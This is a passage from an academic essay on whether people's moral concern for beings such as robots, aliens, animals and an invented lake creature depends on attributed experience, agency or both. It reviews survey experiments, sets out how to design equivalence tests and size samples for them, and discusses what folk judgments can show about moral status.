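Participants attributed far more agency to the robot than to the bear but hardly any more experience, and they didn't think the robot was hurt more. Across individual participants, attributed experience strongly predicted how much people thought Drew was hurt, but attributed agency did not. The 95% interval for the agency coefficient ran from −0.30 to 0.03, so any positive effect is probably small.

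This is weaker evidence for the no-contribution claim than it looks, because the question was whether Drew was *hurt*. Anyone who thinks a robot feels nothing has to say that a push doesn't hurt it, at least in the ordinary sense, even if they think robots matter for some other reason. But when asked about punishment, people thought the culprit deserved about 0.4 points less for mistreating the robot than for mistreating the boy, and about 0.9 points less for mistreating the bear than for mistreating the boy. So they took mistreating the robot more seriously than mistreating the bear, despite attributing almost the same experience to both.

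The difference may not be due to agency, because Reinecke and colleagues compared different kinds of beings rather than varying one capacity at a time. A robot costs more than a teddy bear, so pushing it over could do more damage to somebody's property. Someone who insults a humanoid robot might also seem more likely to insult people. In a better test, researchers would use two robots that differed only in their ability to plan, and ask participants whether mistreating each one was wrong for the robot's own sake.

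The same paper reports judgments from 116 children aged 4 to 13. They rated the robot's agency about as high as the boy's (2.19 and 2.26) but its experience much lower (1.75 and 2.50). They still recommended similar punishment for mistreating the robot or the boy, and much less for mistreating the bear. Since they also thought the robot could feel more than the bear, we can't tell from their answers whether the robot's agency or its experience made the difference.

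### Which aliens to save from a fire

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked 652 English-speaking adults to choose which lives to save. The three experiments were set on a distant planet where scientists had sorted the alien species into pairs. In the second experiment, the two species in each pair were almost identical but differed in one respect, such as whether they could tell very similar shades of red apart. A fire had trapped a group of each species, and the scientists could save only one group. Participants chose which group to save and then rated how true it was that each species was conscious. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined.

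They used a *staircase procedure*, in which each person's choice determines what the next person sees. The first participant chose whether to save 10 aliens that had the feature or 10 that lacked it. If they saved the aliens with the feature, the next participant chose between 10 with it and 11 without it. If they saved the others, the next participant chose between 10 with it and 9 without it. The number without the feature goes up as long as most people save the aliens that have it, and should eventually hover around the point where people are equally likely to choose either group.

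The second experiment had two such chains, one of 105 people and one of 107. The researchers discarded the first ten values from each chain and averaged the rest to get an exchange rate.

| Feature | Number without it that weighed as much as 10 with it |
|---|---|
| Telling very similar objects apart | 16.20 |
| Linking a flash of light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.63 |
| Using a mirror to remove dirt from its forehead | 12.57 |
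| Having DNA made of the same building blocks as ours | 12.18 |
| Having its eyes side by side | 11.08 |
| Having red blood | 10.89 |
| Having two arm-like limbs instead of five | 10.07 |
| Hiding when caught stealing food | 9.72 |

An exchange rate of 16.2 to 10 means that participants, as a group, valued the life of an alien with fine visual discrimination about 1.6 times as much as the life of one without it. Some individuals may always have saved the larger group, while others might have sacrificed any number of aliens to save the ten with better eyesight.

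The third experiment repeated the procedure with 390 people in three chains, this time with a preregistered plan. Every feature except hiding and the number of limbs increased the value people placed on the aliens' lives.

Across the eight features in the second experiment, the more a feature raised consciousness ratings, the higher its exchange rate generally was. The correlation was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.95. When the researchers left out the mirror and hiding, which they count as signs of self-awareness, the correlation among the other six was 0.99. Leaving out cases that fit poorly usually raises a correlation, but the preregistered test in the third experiment confirmed that these two features fitted the pattern worst.

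The most striking exception is hiding, which raised consciousness ratings by about 8 points out of 100 but didn't make people value the aliens more. So a feature can make a species seem more conscious without increasing concern for it. People may not attach moral weight to self-awareness. However, an alien that hides after stealing may also seem sly or aware that it has done wrong, and people may hold this against it. That could cancel out any concern it gains by seeming more conscious, as could also happen with clever but dangerous animals.

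Mazor and colleagues say their results fit Bentham's view better than Kant's, because signs of visual awareness counted for more than signs of self-awareness. This is a weak test of Kant's view, because autonomy in his sense requires much more than the self-awareness needed to notice dirt on one's forehead.

It's also unclear whether the visual features count as experience. The experiment describes cognitive abilities, such as telling shades apart or remembering a light for a second, so participants have to infer what an alien feels. They may save the aliens that are better at telling shades apart because they imagine those aliens see colour more vividly, or because they admire a more capable mind. Experience and agency rise together in the description, so the exchange rates can't show how much either would contribute alone.

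The first experiment, with only 50 participants, included an ability much closer to agency. Some aliens remembered which key would open a box of berries the next day and waited for unripe fruit to ripen, while others did neither. Participants rated the planners about 11 points more conscious and were more inclined to save them. After ten participants, the average number of non-planners had risen from 10 to 13.6. In another pair, both species had good and bad moods, but only one would put up with uncomfortable cold for sweeter berries or look away from angry faces when in a bad mood. In that pair, the number rose only to 12. These chains were too short to give reliable exchange rates, but they showed no sign that planning counts for less than richer feeling. However, planning may have counted only because it made the aliens seem more conscious.

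Most comparisons were between beings that people already thought were conscious. In the second experiment, ratings averaged about 72 out of 100, and having a feature raised them by only 6.5 points on average. The results are therefore evidence about what makes a life matter more, but not about whether people would save something they firmly believed was unconscious.

Mazor and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about consciousness explain why people favour aliens with human-like biology. In a separate preregistered experiment, 502 adults read about three species that differed only in the colour of their blood, and chose between saving 11 green-blooded aliens, 10 yellow-blooded ones or 10 red-blooded ones. Half read that all three species had the same level of consciousness and experienced the world in exactly the same way. The other half read only that their blood was the same temperature.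 If people favoured red blood because it made aliens seem more conscious, the statement about consciousness should have weakened the preference.

It had no detectable effect of that kind. Nearly nine in ten participants saved the larger, green-blooded group. Of the 251 people who read about equal consciousness, 29 saved the red-blooded aliens, compared with 23 of the 251 who read about equal temperature. That is 2.4 percentage points more, the opposite of the prediction, with an approximate 95% interval from −2.9 to 7.7. The interval includes a small reduction, so beliefs about consciousness may explain part of the preference for red-blooded aliens. These beliefs are unlikely to explain all of it, because among the 33 people who read about equal consciousness and didn't save the green-blooded aliens, 29 saved the red-blooded aliens rather than the yellow-blooded ones.

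If those participants believed what they read, blood colour affected whose lives they saved for some reason other than experience. Red blood isn't a form of agency, so the no-contribution claim could still be true. But the result counts against the stronger claim that attributed experience alone determines how much people care.

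## Comparisons that could show agency contributes nothing

In earlier experiments, agency raised people's concern for aliens but had no detectable effect on their concern for monkeys. None of those experiments was designed to show that agency makes no difference. A new experiment could show this, at least for the descriptive version of the no-contribution claim, but it would need careful descriptions and far more participants than usual.

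### Four versions of one creature

Suppose biologists have found an unknown creature in a lake under the ice of a distant moon. Experimenters write four descriptions of it and give each participant one at random.

| | No agency | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **No experience** | Drifts towards warm water by reflex and feels nothing | Stores food, works out new routes and revises plans that fail, but feels nothing |
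| **Experience** | Drifts towards warm water by reflex, and feels warmth, cold, pleasure and pain | Stores food, works out new routes and revises plans that fail, and feels warmth, cold, pleasure and pain |

An invented creature is useful because nobody has firm opinions about how to treat it. The descriptions should differ only in whether the creature plans or drifts, with details such as size and lifespan kept the same. Both should present the creature as harmless and common, as Mazor and colleagues did with the aliens in their blood-colour experiment. Otherwise, readers might assume that a creature that plans is more dangerous or rarer than one that drifts.

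Participants then rate how wrong it would be, for the creature's own sake, to kill it to make room for a cable. Each claim about experience and agency concerns a different comparison between the four groups.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Experience only against neither | No more concern for the creature that feels |
| Necessity | Agency only against neither | More concern for the creature that plans |
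| No contribution | Agency only against neither, and both against experience only | A difference in concern within either pair |

The comparison for sufficiency works only if people don't care at all about the creature with neither capacity. Some may think every living thing matters a little, so the experimenters should also ask whether there is any reason, for the creature's own sake, not to kill it. If many people say yes even for the creature with neither capacity, they don't treat experience as necessary, and they may care about the creature that feels simply because it is alive.

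To test the claim that agency contributes nothing, the experimenters have to examine the two pairs separately. Agency might make people care more about a creature that feels nothing, because its projects impress them, and less, by the same amount, about a creature that feels, because it seems able to look after itself. The average effect across the two pairs would then be zero, even though agency made a difference in both.

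### When is a difference small enough?

If a study with 50 people per description found no statistically significant difference between the two creatures that feel, that would be very weak evidence that agency contributes nothing. Even if agency raised concern by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), a study of this size would miss the effect about 83% of the time.

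Researchers often overlook this. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one social psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant result.

In an *equivalence test*, experimenters assume that agency has a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. They first choose the smallest difference they would care about, such as 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. They then try to reject both the hypothesis that agency raises concern by at least 0.2 and the hypothesis that it lowers concern by at least 0.2, each with a 5% risk of error. If they can reject both, they conclude that the true effect lies between the two bounds. In practice, they can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

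Lakens illustrates the test with research on moral judgment. One experiment had found that people exposed to organic food judged others more harshly. In a replication, the average harshness on a seven-point scale was 5.22 for 89 people exposed to organic food and 5.25 for 95 others. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.19 to 0.25 points, well within the replicators' bounds of ±0.384 points. With bounds of ±0.2 standard deviations, or ±0.18 points, the replication would have failed the test even though the two averages were almost identical.

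If the true effect is zero, the number of people needed for each description is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

where Δ is the bound in standard deviations. A 5% risk of error on each side makes z₁ 1.645. For an 80% chance of passing the test, z₂ is 1.282, which allows a 10% chance of an estimate that is too high and a 10% chance of one that is too low. With a bound of 0.2, n is 2 × 2.927² / 0.04, or about 428.

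The experiment supports the no-contribution claim only if it passes both comparisons. They involve different people, so the chance of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Raising it to 81% requires a 90% chance of passing each one. This makes z₂ 1.645 and n about 541 per description, or 2,164 people across all four. Because the formula divides by the square of the bound, halving the bound quadruples the number of people needed.

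| Bound | Chance of passing one comparison | Chance of passing both | People per description | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 64% | 428 | 1,712 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 81% | 541 | 2,164 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 64% | 1,713 | 6,852 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 2,165 | 8,660 |

These chances also assume that agency has no effect. If agency raised concern by 0.1 standard deviations in one pair, that comparison would pass only about half the time in a study with 541 people per description and a bound of 0.2.

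There is no obvious reason to choose 0.2. Lakens notes that psychological theories rarely specify which effects are too small to matter, and suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to study. With 100 people per description, that would mean a bound of about 0.41, which is far too wide to support a claim that agency adds nothing. Comparing agency with experience would be more informative. If experience raises concern by one standard deviation, a bound of 0.2 allows agency up to a fifth of that effect, so passing the test would show that agency contributes much less than experience does.

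The experimenters should also fix the bound in points on the scale, because a bound set in standard deviations would be looser in a worse experiment. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a bound of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.3 points. If careless answers increase the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the same bound is 0.5 points.

No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, and a large study can pass the equivalence test while providing evidence against the literal claim that agency contributes nothing. Suppose a study with 2,165 people per description finds that agency raises concern by 0.08 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14, which excludes zero but lies well within bounds of ±0.2. Agency would then probably make a difference, but one too small for the experimenters to care about.

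### What readers add to the description

Readers who learn that a creature plans may also imagine that it feels frustrated when its plans fail. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied a similar problem by telling 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Participants thought the country was richer and more likely to be mostly Christian if they had read that it was a democracy than if they had read that it wasn't, although the text mentioned neither wealth nor religion.

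Asking participants to think about the case in general terms didn't reduce their unwanted inferences. Adding details about trade and alliances reduced inferences about those subjects, but not about unrelated ones. Similarly, readers who learn only that a creature can't feel pain may still assume it gets bored.

Making the country's government depend on chance worked best. In this version, the president of a fragile democracy was shot. Some participants read that the president survived and democracy continued, while others read that the president died and the army took over. Because luck decided the outcome, participants had little reason to think the country had been richer or more Christian beforehand.

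The experimenters could similarly make all the lake creatures alike at birth, until a virus strikes at random and leaves some unable to plan. Readers would then have no reason to think the planners were born with richer feelings, but they could still think that planning itself brings new feelings, such as dread of losing a store of food. The shooting avoids this problem because it can't change what the country was like earlier, whereas a creature's plans could affect what it feels now.

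The experimenters therefore have to ask what participants think the creature feels. They should do so after the moral questions, since asking about pain may make people think of it. A non-significant difference in the answers isn't enough here either, so they need their own equivalence test. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis), another write-up of the conjoint experiment on artificial beings, mentions a question about whether such beings could ever feel pain or pleasure, but doesn't use the answers in its analysis. It would have been useful to know whether people who answered "definitely not" were nonetheless more protective of beings that act on moral judgments.

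The creature that plans but feels nothing is probably the hardest to believe in. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of a person, which behaves just like the original but "all is dark inside". Of the participants who accepted that its body and behaviour were the same, only 16–20% denied that it was conscious, depending on the wording of the question. The figure was 31–40% when the description called the duplicate a "zombie", so the experimenters should give the lake creature a neutral name.

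People may accept the description of the lake creature more readily because it is much less like a human. Fischer and Sytsma also used a metaphor that readers can take to mean that the duplicate is full of dark thoughts. But even a little disbelief can spoil the comparison. Suppose experience raises concern by 1.5 standard deviations and agency adds nothing. If 30% of readers secretly believe that the unfeeling planner feels, and nobody believes this about the drifter, average concern will be 0.45 standard deviations higher for the planner than for the drifter. This spurious effect stays below 0.2 standard deviations only if no more than about 13% of readers hold that belief.

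Discarding the sceptics would also make the two groups less comparable. People who read about the planner have more to disbelieve, so more of them would be discarded, and those who remain may be unusually reluctant to see minds in anything. Almost everyone who read about the drifter would remain. Exclusions can also remove a large share of the sample. Fischer and Sytsma's attention and comprehension checks left 247 of 638 participants, although they report that these exclusions didn't affect their key findings. It would be safer to revise the descriptions in pilot studies until few people doubt them, then analyse everyone's answers.

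People might find an unfeeling planner more believable if it is a robot. McLaughlin and Rose found that people largely reject the idea that robots made of silicon and steel would have the same conscious states as living beings that behave the same way. But for the same reason, people might not believe in a robot that feels. With an animal, they might not believe that it feels nothing, so the experimenters should run all four versions with more than one kind of being.

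Someone who reads that a creature "has no experience" may think it is untrained, and Sytsma and Machery question whether ordinary people have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness at all. Describing the creature as free of pain and pleasure would be clearer but would leave open whether it is a Vulcan, with other kinds of conscious experience. The description should rule out each kind of experience in plain words. For example, it could say that the creature detects obstacles only as a burglar alarm detects movement, with no sights, sounds, moods or conscious thoughts.

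The experimenters could also add two creatures, one with agency and one without, that consciously see and hear but feel nothing pleasant or unpleasant. This would show whether people care about neutral experience, and whether agency makes a difference when a creature has only that kind of experience. The study would then include three comparisons between creatures with and without agency. To keep an 81% chance of passing all three with a bound of 0.2, it would need about 600 people for each of six descriptions, or 3,600 in total.

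### Why adjusting for attributed feeling can mislead

Learning that a creature plans can raise people's concern for it in two ways. They may care about it more because it plans, which is a *direct effect* of agency, or because they infer that it feels more, which is an *indirect effect*. The no-contribution claim rules out only the direct effect.

Researchers often look for a direct effect by asking participants how much the creature feels and then comparing those who gave the same answer. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, warn that controlling for a variable on the path between cause and effect can bias the result. Suppose some participants are soft-hearted, so they attribute more feeling to every creature and also care more about it. Each participant's concern equals the feeling they attribute, plus one point if they are soft-hearted and one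 point if the creature plans.

| Reader | Creature | Feeling attributed | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-headed | Doesn't plan | 2 | 2 |
| Soft-hearted | Doesn't plan | 3 | 4 |
| Hard-headed | Plans | 3 | 4 |
| Soft-hearted | Plans | 4 | 6 |

For both kinds of reader, planning raises concern by two points, one directly and one by raising attributed feeling. But 3 is the only feeling rating that readers of both descriptions gave, and the concern of those who gave it is 4 whether or not the creature plans. The direct effect doesn't show up because this compares soft-hearted readers of the description without planning to hard-headed readers of the description with it. An analyst who couldn't tell the two kinds of reader apart would wrongly conclude that agency contributes nothing.

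The opposite error can also occur if the question about feeling covers only pain. Agency may then seem to have a direct effect when people are responding to other experiences they attribute to the creature.

Acharya and colleagues recommend estimating the *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of one factor when another is held fixed. The four descriptions are an attempt to do this experimentally by fixing what the creature feels and varying only whether it plans. Two more descriptions, one with agency and one without, could omit its feelings. If agency raises concern by 0.5 standard deviations when the descriptions omit the creature's feelings, but by only 0.1 when they specify them, readers' beliefs about those feelings account for much of the larger effect.

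The remaining 0.1 is a direct effect of agency only if participants believed that the two creatures felt the same things. Participants who don't believe this will usually attribute more feeling to the planner, which makes agency look more important than it is. If a study still found almost no effect of agency, that would be fairly good evidence that agency contributes nothing, unless something else, such as fear of clever creatures, had cancelled out a real effect.

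### Hurting, killing, deceiving and overriding a choice

People may think agency matters for some wrongs and not for others. LaTourelle (2022), in *Murdering and Murderable Minds*, used separate measures for killing, murdering, wronging and punishing, and concluded that beliefs about a victim's mind can't explain people's intuitions about unjustifiable killing. If that is right, a study that asked only about killing could miss an effect of agency on other moral judgments.

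The experimenters should ask about at least four kinds of treatment, but they can't use the same words for every creature. Nobody can hurt a creature that feels nothing, or override the choice of one that makes no choices. Participants could instead judge the same physical acts in all four groups:

- cutting off a limb that will grow back;
- killing the creature instantly;
- luring it into an empty cave with a warm lamp;
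- carrying it from one pool to another that is just as safe.

The lamp would deceive a planner, which would take it as a sign of a warm spring. A drifter would just follow the heat and would have ended up in its pool by chance, whereas a planner would have chosen its pool.

If participants object more to moving the planner when both creatures feel, they may be respecting its choices rather than judging that it matters more. Greater opposition to cutting or killing the planner would be better evidence against the claim that agency contributes nothing.

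But moving the planner is a fair test if neither creature feels anything. Participants might think people may do whatever they like to the drifter, but object, for the planner's own sake, to moving the planner. They would then believe that a being that feels nothing can matter, and that agency makes it matter. This would count against both the claim that conscious experience is necessary and the claim that agency contributes nothing.

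If nearly everyone chooses "not at all wrong" for both unfeeling creatures, they may still care slightly more about the planner but have no way to express it. A scale from 0 to 100 would help, as would asking people which group to save from a rockfall.

Mazor and colleagues' staircase procedure could measure how many drifters people value as much as 10 planners. If agency contributes nothing, the number should stay close to 10. To see how far it could stray by chance, Mazor and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of their first experiment. In each choice, the simulated participants had an 80% chance of saving the larger group and otherwise chose at random. The average final number was above 11 or below 9 in 368 of the simulations. Seeing both descriptions together may lead people to assume that planning is supposed to matter, so the experimenters should also collect separate ratings.

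Measuring four acts with two comparisons each takes eight tests, which also creates more opportunities for error. Even if agency has no effect, with 541 people per description the chance of passing all eight equivalence tests could be as low as 0.9⁸, or 43%. About 750 people per description, or 3,000 in total, would restore it to at least 81%. Critics who search the same data for an effect of agency risk finding one that doesn't exist. If the eight tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

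### One effect against many near-zero results

The claim that agency contributes nothing covers every kind of being, so one robust effect of agency on concern is enough to refute it. To count as robust, the effect should replicate when other researchers repeat the experiment. Participants should believe that the two creatures being compared feel the same things, and should object to a creature's treatment for its own sake. The researchers should also have specified the test in advance rather than picking the best result from eight tests.

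Supporting the claim would take many more experiments, because people might judge robots differently from animals, or judge both differently in India and Italy. Mazor and colleagues recruited only English-speaking adults from one online platform, and they caution that their results may not be universal. Testing three kinds of being in four countries would require 12 experiments, with 2,164 participants in each and almost 26,000 in total. Even if agency had no effect in any of them, each experiment would have only an 81% chance of passing both comparisons, so the chance that all 12 would pass is about 8%.

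Combining the results would estimate the average effect more precisely, and Lakens expects that narrow bounds like 0.1 will usually require it. But the average could be close to zero even if agency mattered a great deal for robots in one country. Likewise, if agency made half the participants in a single experiment care more and the other half care less by the same amount, the average effect would be zero although everyone's concern depended on agency. The experimenters would therefore also have to check whether agency made people's answers more varied.

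A critic can concentrate on the case where agency seems most likely to matter. Suppose the critic suspects that agency raises people's concern for robots by 0.3 standard deviations. Lakens's figures imply that 176 people per description, or 352 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The original study and three replications would need about 1,400 participants, compared with the defender's 26,000.

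## What people's judgments can show about what matters morally

Suppose experiments like the one with the lake creature found that, in every country and for every kind of being, people cared about whatever they believed could feel and about nothing else. Suppose also that learning that a being could plan never changed their answers. The strong thesis and the no-contribution claim would then both be true on the descriptive reading, but someone could still ask whether all these people were right.

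No experiment on the creatures themselves could test the normative claim. Researchers who want to know whether a drug shrinks tumours can give it to some patients and not to others, then measure the tumours. A similar test of the normative claim would remove a being's experience, leave everything else about it unchanged and check whether it still mattered morally. Siewert imagined this operation, and Levy calls it a "phenolectomy". No surgeon could perform it, because an anaesthetic that stops a patient feeling also stops her planning and choosing. Even if a surgeon could, and a reliable consciousness meter showed that the patient's experience had gone, we would have only people's judgments about whether she still mattered.

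Philosophers therefore imagine two situations that are almost identical, except that only one contains experience, and ask whether one seems better or worse than the other. Dung calls this the typical way to find out whether something is valuable in itself. Researchers can use a survey to ask many more people the same question.

### From what people judge to what matters

A *considered judgment* is one that a person makes calmly, knows the relevant facts about and would keep after thinking it over. The perfect result might support the normative claim like this:

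1. People's considered judgments about which beings matter, and how much, depend only on the experience they attribute to those beings.
2. People's considered judgments are evidence about what in fact matters.
3. Therefore, there is some evidence that only experience matters.

On present evidence, the first premise is probably false. In Sytsma and Machery's experiments, people showed more concern for aliens that had agency, and being human seems to count as well. Kahane and Caviola's *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?* reports a study in which 203 people judged whether it would be permissible to kill 10 individuals to develop a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same kind. Some participants were told the individuals were puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain, and others that they were patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost that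 capacity. People thought it was worse to kill the patients (an average of 3.10, against 3.80 for the puppies, where lower numbers mean more wrong). They may have been thinking of the patients' families or earlier wishes, but their judgments didn't depend only on how much the individuals could feel.

Even a perfect result might not reflect people's considered judgments. People answer most online vignettes within minutes, and the instructions they receive can affect their answers. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), psychologists told some participants to trust their gut reactions to moral dilemmas and others to think about reasons for their answers. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms. Researchers could instead ask people directly which capacities count. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey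 of AI researchers and the public, included a question about how much each of several capacities contributes to an entity's deserving moral consideration for its own sake. But Kahane and Caviola point to considerable evidence that the general principles people endorse often have little to do with their judgments about particular cases.

The second premise is modest, since it says only that considered judgments are *some* evidence. How much depends on whether people would have judged differently if the truth had been different. Suppose you are 30% confident that only experience matters. You think there is a 60% chance that people's judgments would depend only on experience if this were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. The perfect result should raise your confidence to

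(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

If you then learn that an inborn kind of empathy would have made people judge this way whatever the moral truth was, the two chances become equal and your confidence should return to 30%.

Adding participants doesn't solve this problem. If 101 people each had a 60% chance of being right about a moral question, and they reached their answers independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but that would fall to about 2% if each person had only a 40% chance. People who share an instinct or an upbringing don't reach their answers independently, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one.

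The conclusion that only experience matters also needs support for the word "only". People who ignore a creature's plans may have judged that plans don't matter, or they may have failed to notice that plans do matter. The perfect result would therefore be stronger evidence that experience matters than that agency doesn't.

### Two cues and two traditions

Sytsma and Machery use their two cues, experience and agency, to explain why philosophers disagree. They hypothesize that the traditions of Bentham and Kant each reflect one cue, and argue that their experiments make this causal link more plausible.

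The link is still speculative. People today might respond to both cues partly because they grew up in societies that Bentham and Kant influenced. The agency cue also matches Kant's theory poorly, because an alien could have a complex mind and way of life without ever asking whether its reasons were good ones. And if ordinary people use both cues, the cues alone don't explain why a philosopher would build a theory on one and dismiss the other, though a preference for simple theories might be part of the explanation.

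*Two Minds vs Two Philosophies* (Gray and Schein, 2012) offers a competing psychological account, which links perceived experience to moral rights and perceived agency to responsibility. If this account is right, it is harder to see Kant's view of moral standing as a product of how people ordinarily decide who has it.

But if Sytsma and Machery are right, and both cues are reliable guides to what matters, each tradition is right about the capacity it emphasises and wrong to exclude the other. This would resemble Mogensen's pluralism, on which being a welfare subject and being autonomous can each confer moral status. The no-contribution claim would then be false. The strong thesis might survive, but only if nothing could have the relevant kind of agency without experience.

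If the cues are unreliable, both traditions lose some of their support. If we don't know whether the cues are reliable, the hypothesis leaves support for both roughly unchanged, except that it weakens one argument a follower of Bentham might make. The agreement between philosophers and ordinary people that suffering matters isn't independent confirmation if the philosophers' theory grew out of the ordinary cue.

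### What a debunking argument needs

A *debunking argument* tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of where it came from. According to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011), such an argument needs two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't track the truth. For example, someone who chooses a belief by tossing a coin has no justification for it, even if it happens to be true.

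Every belief has causes, so identifying a belief's causes isn't enough to discredit it. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, critics would still have to answer Marx's reasons. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't cast doubt on relativity. To discredit a belief, a process that doesn't track the truth must explain it so fully that nothing that would have led the person to the truth played a part.

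Sytsma and Machery's hypothesis could supply a causal premise for a debunking argument against Kant, but a critic would also have to show that people would be just as impressed by agency if it didn't matter morally. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Explaining a competent mathematician's beliefs only by brain processes and schooling would leave out her understanding of the proofs. If people can recognise moral reasons, a purely causal account of their moral beliefs would be incomplete in the same way.

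It's hard to establish the epistemic premise without taking a side on what matters. Someone who thinks only suffering counts will say that empathy helps us see what matters and that admiration for clever beings is a distraction. A Kantian may say that empathy makes us favour puppies over people. The neuroscientist and philosopher Joshua Greene, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018), accepts that scientific findings yield a moral conclusion only when combined with a moral premise.

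Kahane notes that a successful debunking argument removes the justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false, and that both sides of a dispute may be vulnerable to such arguments. Even if admiration for clever beings turned out to be an unreliable guide to what matters morally, agency could still contribute to moral considerability.

Evolutionary arguments are especially hard to use against only one side. Natural selection could explain why people value capable companions, but it explains at least as easily why they hate pain. Kahane argues that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will force a radical revision of our values. A defender of experience who uses evolutionary debunking against Kant therefore needs another reason to think that pain is bad. Introspection is the obvious candidate, but Dung and Kammerer disagree about whether it can be trusted on this point.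 Kammerer (2024) replies to Dung's defence in *Sentientism still under threat*.

### Checking a philosopher's intuition

Surveys are most clearly useful when a philosopher claims that an intuition is common. Kagan supposed that most people would comfortably kill one rabbit to save five, although they would not kill one person to save five. Kahane and Caviola summarise ten studies of such claims, with 4,662 participants. In one study, 46.5% of participants said it would never be right to kill 10 humans, however many other humans this saved, while only 18.3% said the same about killing 10 pigs to save other pigs. As Kagan expected, people were much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans. But across the studies they still tended to think sacrificing animals was somewhat wrong, and more wrong for dogs than for pigs.

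Philosophers treat common intuitions as evidence. McMahan, whom Kahane and Caviola quote, regards them as "presumptively reliable" unless collective self-interest, factual error or some other discrediting source explains them. Surveys can help show whether an intuition is common, and experiments can help identify its source. Kahane (2013), in *The armchair and the trolley*, argues that people who trust moral intuitions therefore have reason to use psychological evidence, which can help justify moral principles as well as discredit them.

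Philosophers might say that they rely on the careful intuitions of people who have studied a problem for years, not on the hasty answers of bored participants. Kahane and Caviola reply that McMahan and Kagan explicitly appeal to *common* intuitions. Whether philosophers' intuitions differ is also an empirical question, and the published remarks of a few philosophers can't settle it.

Experts' judgments may be distorted too. Most philosophers think the experience machine refutes the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates disagree, and that few of those who disagree become philosophers. Agreement within the profession may therefore partly reflect who enters it. The same selection could affect intuitions about zombies and Vulcans, although philosophers disagree with one another about those cases.

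### Why people put humans first

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) investigated whether people believe humans should have moral priority over other beings (*moral anthropocentrism*) because they think humans have more advanced minds or simply because they favour their own species. Across six studies, 2,217 participants chose between individuals in urgent need of help. Most put humans first even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Participants gave more weight to animals with more advanced capacities, but never enough to reverse the overall preference for humans.

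In the last study, participants considered either a monkey or an "Atlan", a member of an invented extraterrestrial species. The two were described as having identical mental capacities, and participants rated those capacities about equally. Yet 82% would help a human before the monkey, while 63% would help a human before the Atlan. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people may be biased against animals in particular, though they consider this evidence exploratory.

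Caviola and colleagues write that findings about people's moral judgments "cannot, of course, resolve" the ethical debate, but think they could contribute to it in two ways. Psychologists might discover that a moral view depends on something widely agreed to be irrelevant, which would weaken the case for it. Or they might find that philosophers defend a common view on grounds that play no part in why people hold it. For example, some philosophers say that severely impaired humans have full moral status because they belong to a species whose typical members can reason, but participants' choices didn't depend significantly on what was typical of a species. Caviola and colleagues add that these philosophers therefore can't assume that ordinary judgments support their principle, though this doesn't show that the principle is false.

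The first kind of contribution requires agreement about what is irrelevant. Caviola and colleagues conclude that anthropocentrism is partly prejudice, because they think species membership alone can't make an individual more valuable. But many participants also thought that members of other intelligent species should put their own kind first. They may have been thinking of something like family loyalty. Parents who rescue their own child needn't believe that other children matter less. Part of the preference for humans may therefore be neither a prejudice nor a judgment about moral status.

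Research on children has similar limits. Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 61% of adults would save one human over 100 dogs, while 71% of children aged 6 to 10 would save the dogs. The children's ratings of human and animal minds were broadly similar to the adults'. This suggests that people acquire much of their preference for humans as they grow up. But people also learn truths as they grow up, such as those of arithmetic, so the study doesn't show whether the adults had learned a prejudice or a moral truth.

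Discounting a preference for humans would help the strong thesis a little by making it easier to dismiss the judgment that killing unfeeling patients is worse than killing puppies. But it wouldn't provide evidence for the thesis.

### Evidence that doesn't come from surveys

A moral theory gains support if it explains judgments that people have good reason to trust. Dung points out that if experience matters, that would explain why surgeons should anaesthetise their patients. A theory on which agency matters too can give the same explanation, so the example doesn't support the view that only experience matters. Defenders of that view need cases that the rival theory explains less well. In Mogensen's example, a vegan housemate's stew contains meat, which may make her experience no worse if she never finds out. This case seems to favour the rival theory. Defenders of the no-contribution claim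 have to deny that anyone wronged her, or show that her agency affects what we owe her without making her matter more.

Hard cases also test whether a theory fits with a person's other beliefs. The strong thesis implies that Chalmers's simple blob matters for its own sake and that Kagan's robots don't. Someone who is more confident that either implication is false than that the thesis is true has a reason to give up the thesis. If they accept both implications, these cases give them no objection to it, but an explanation of why bare experience is enough, without relying on pleasure, pain or desire, would give them more support for it.

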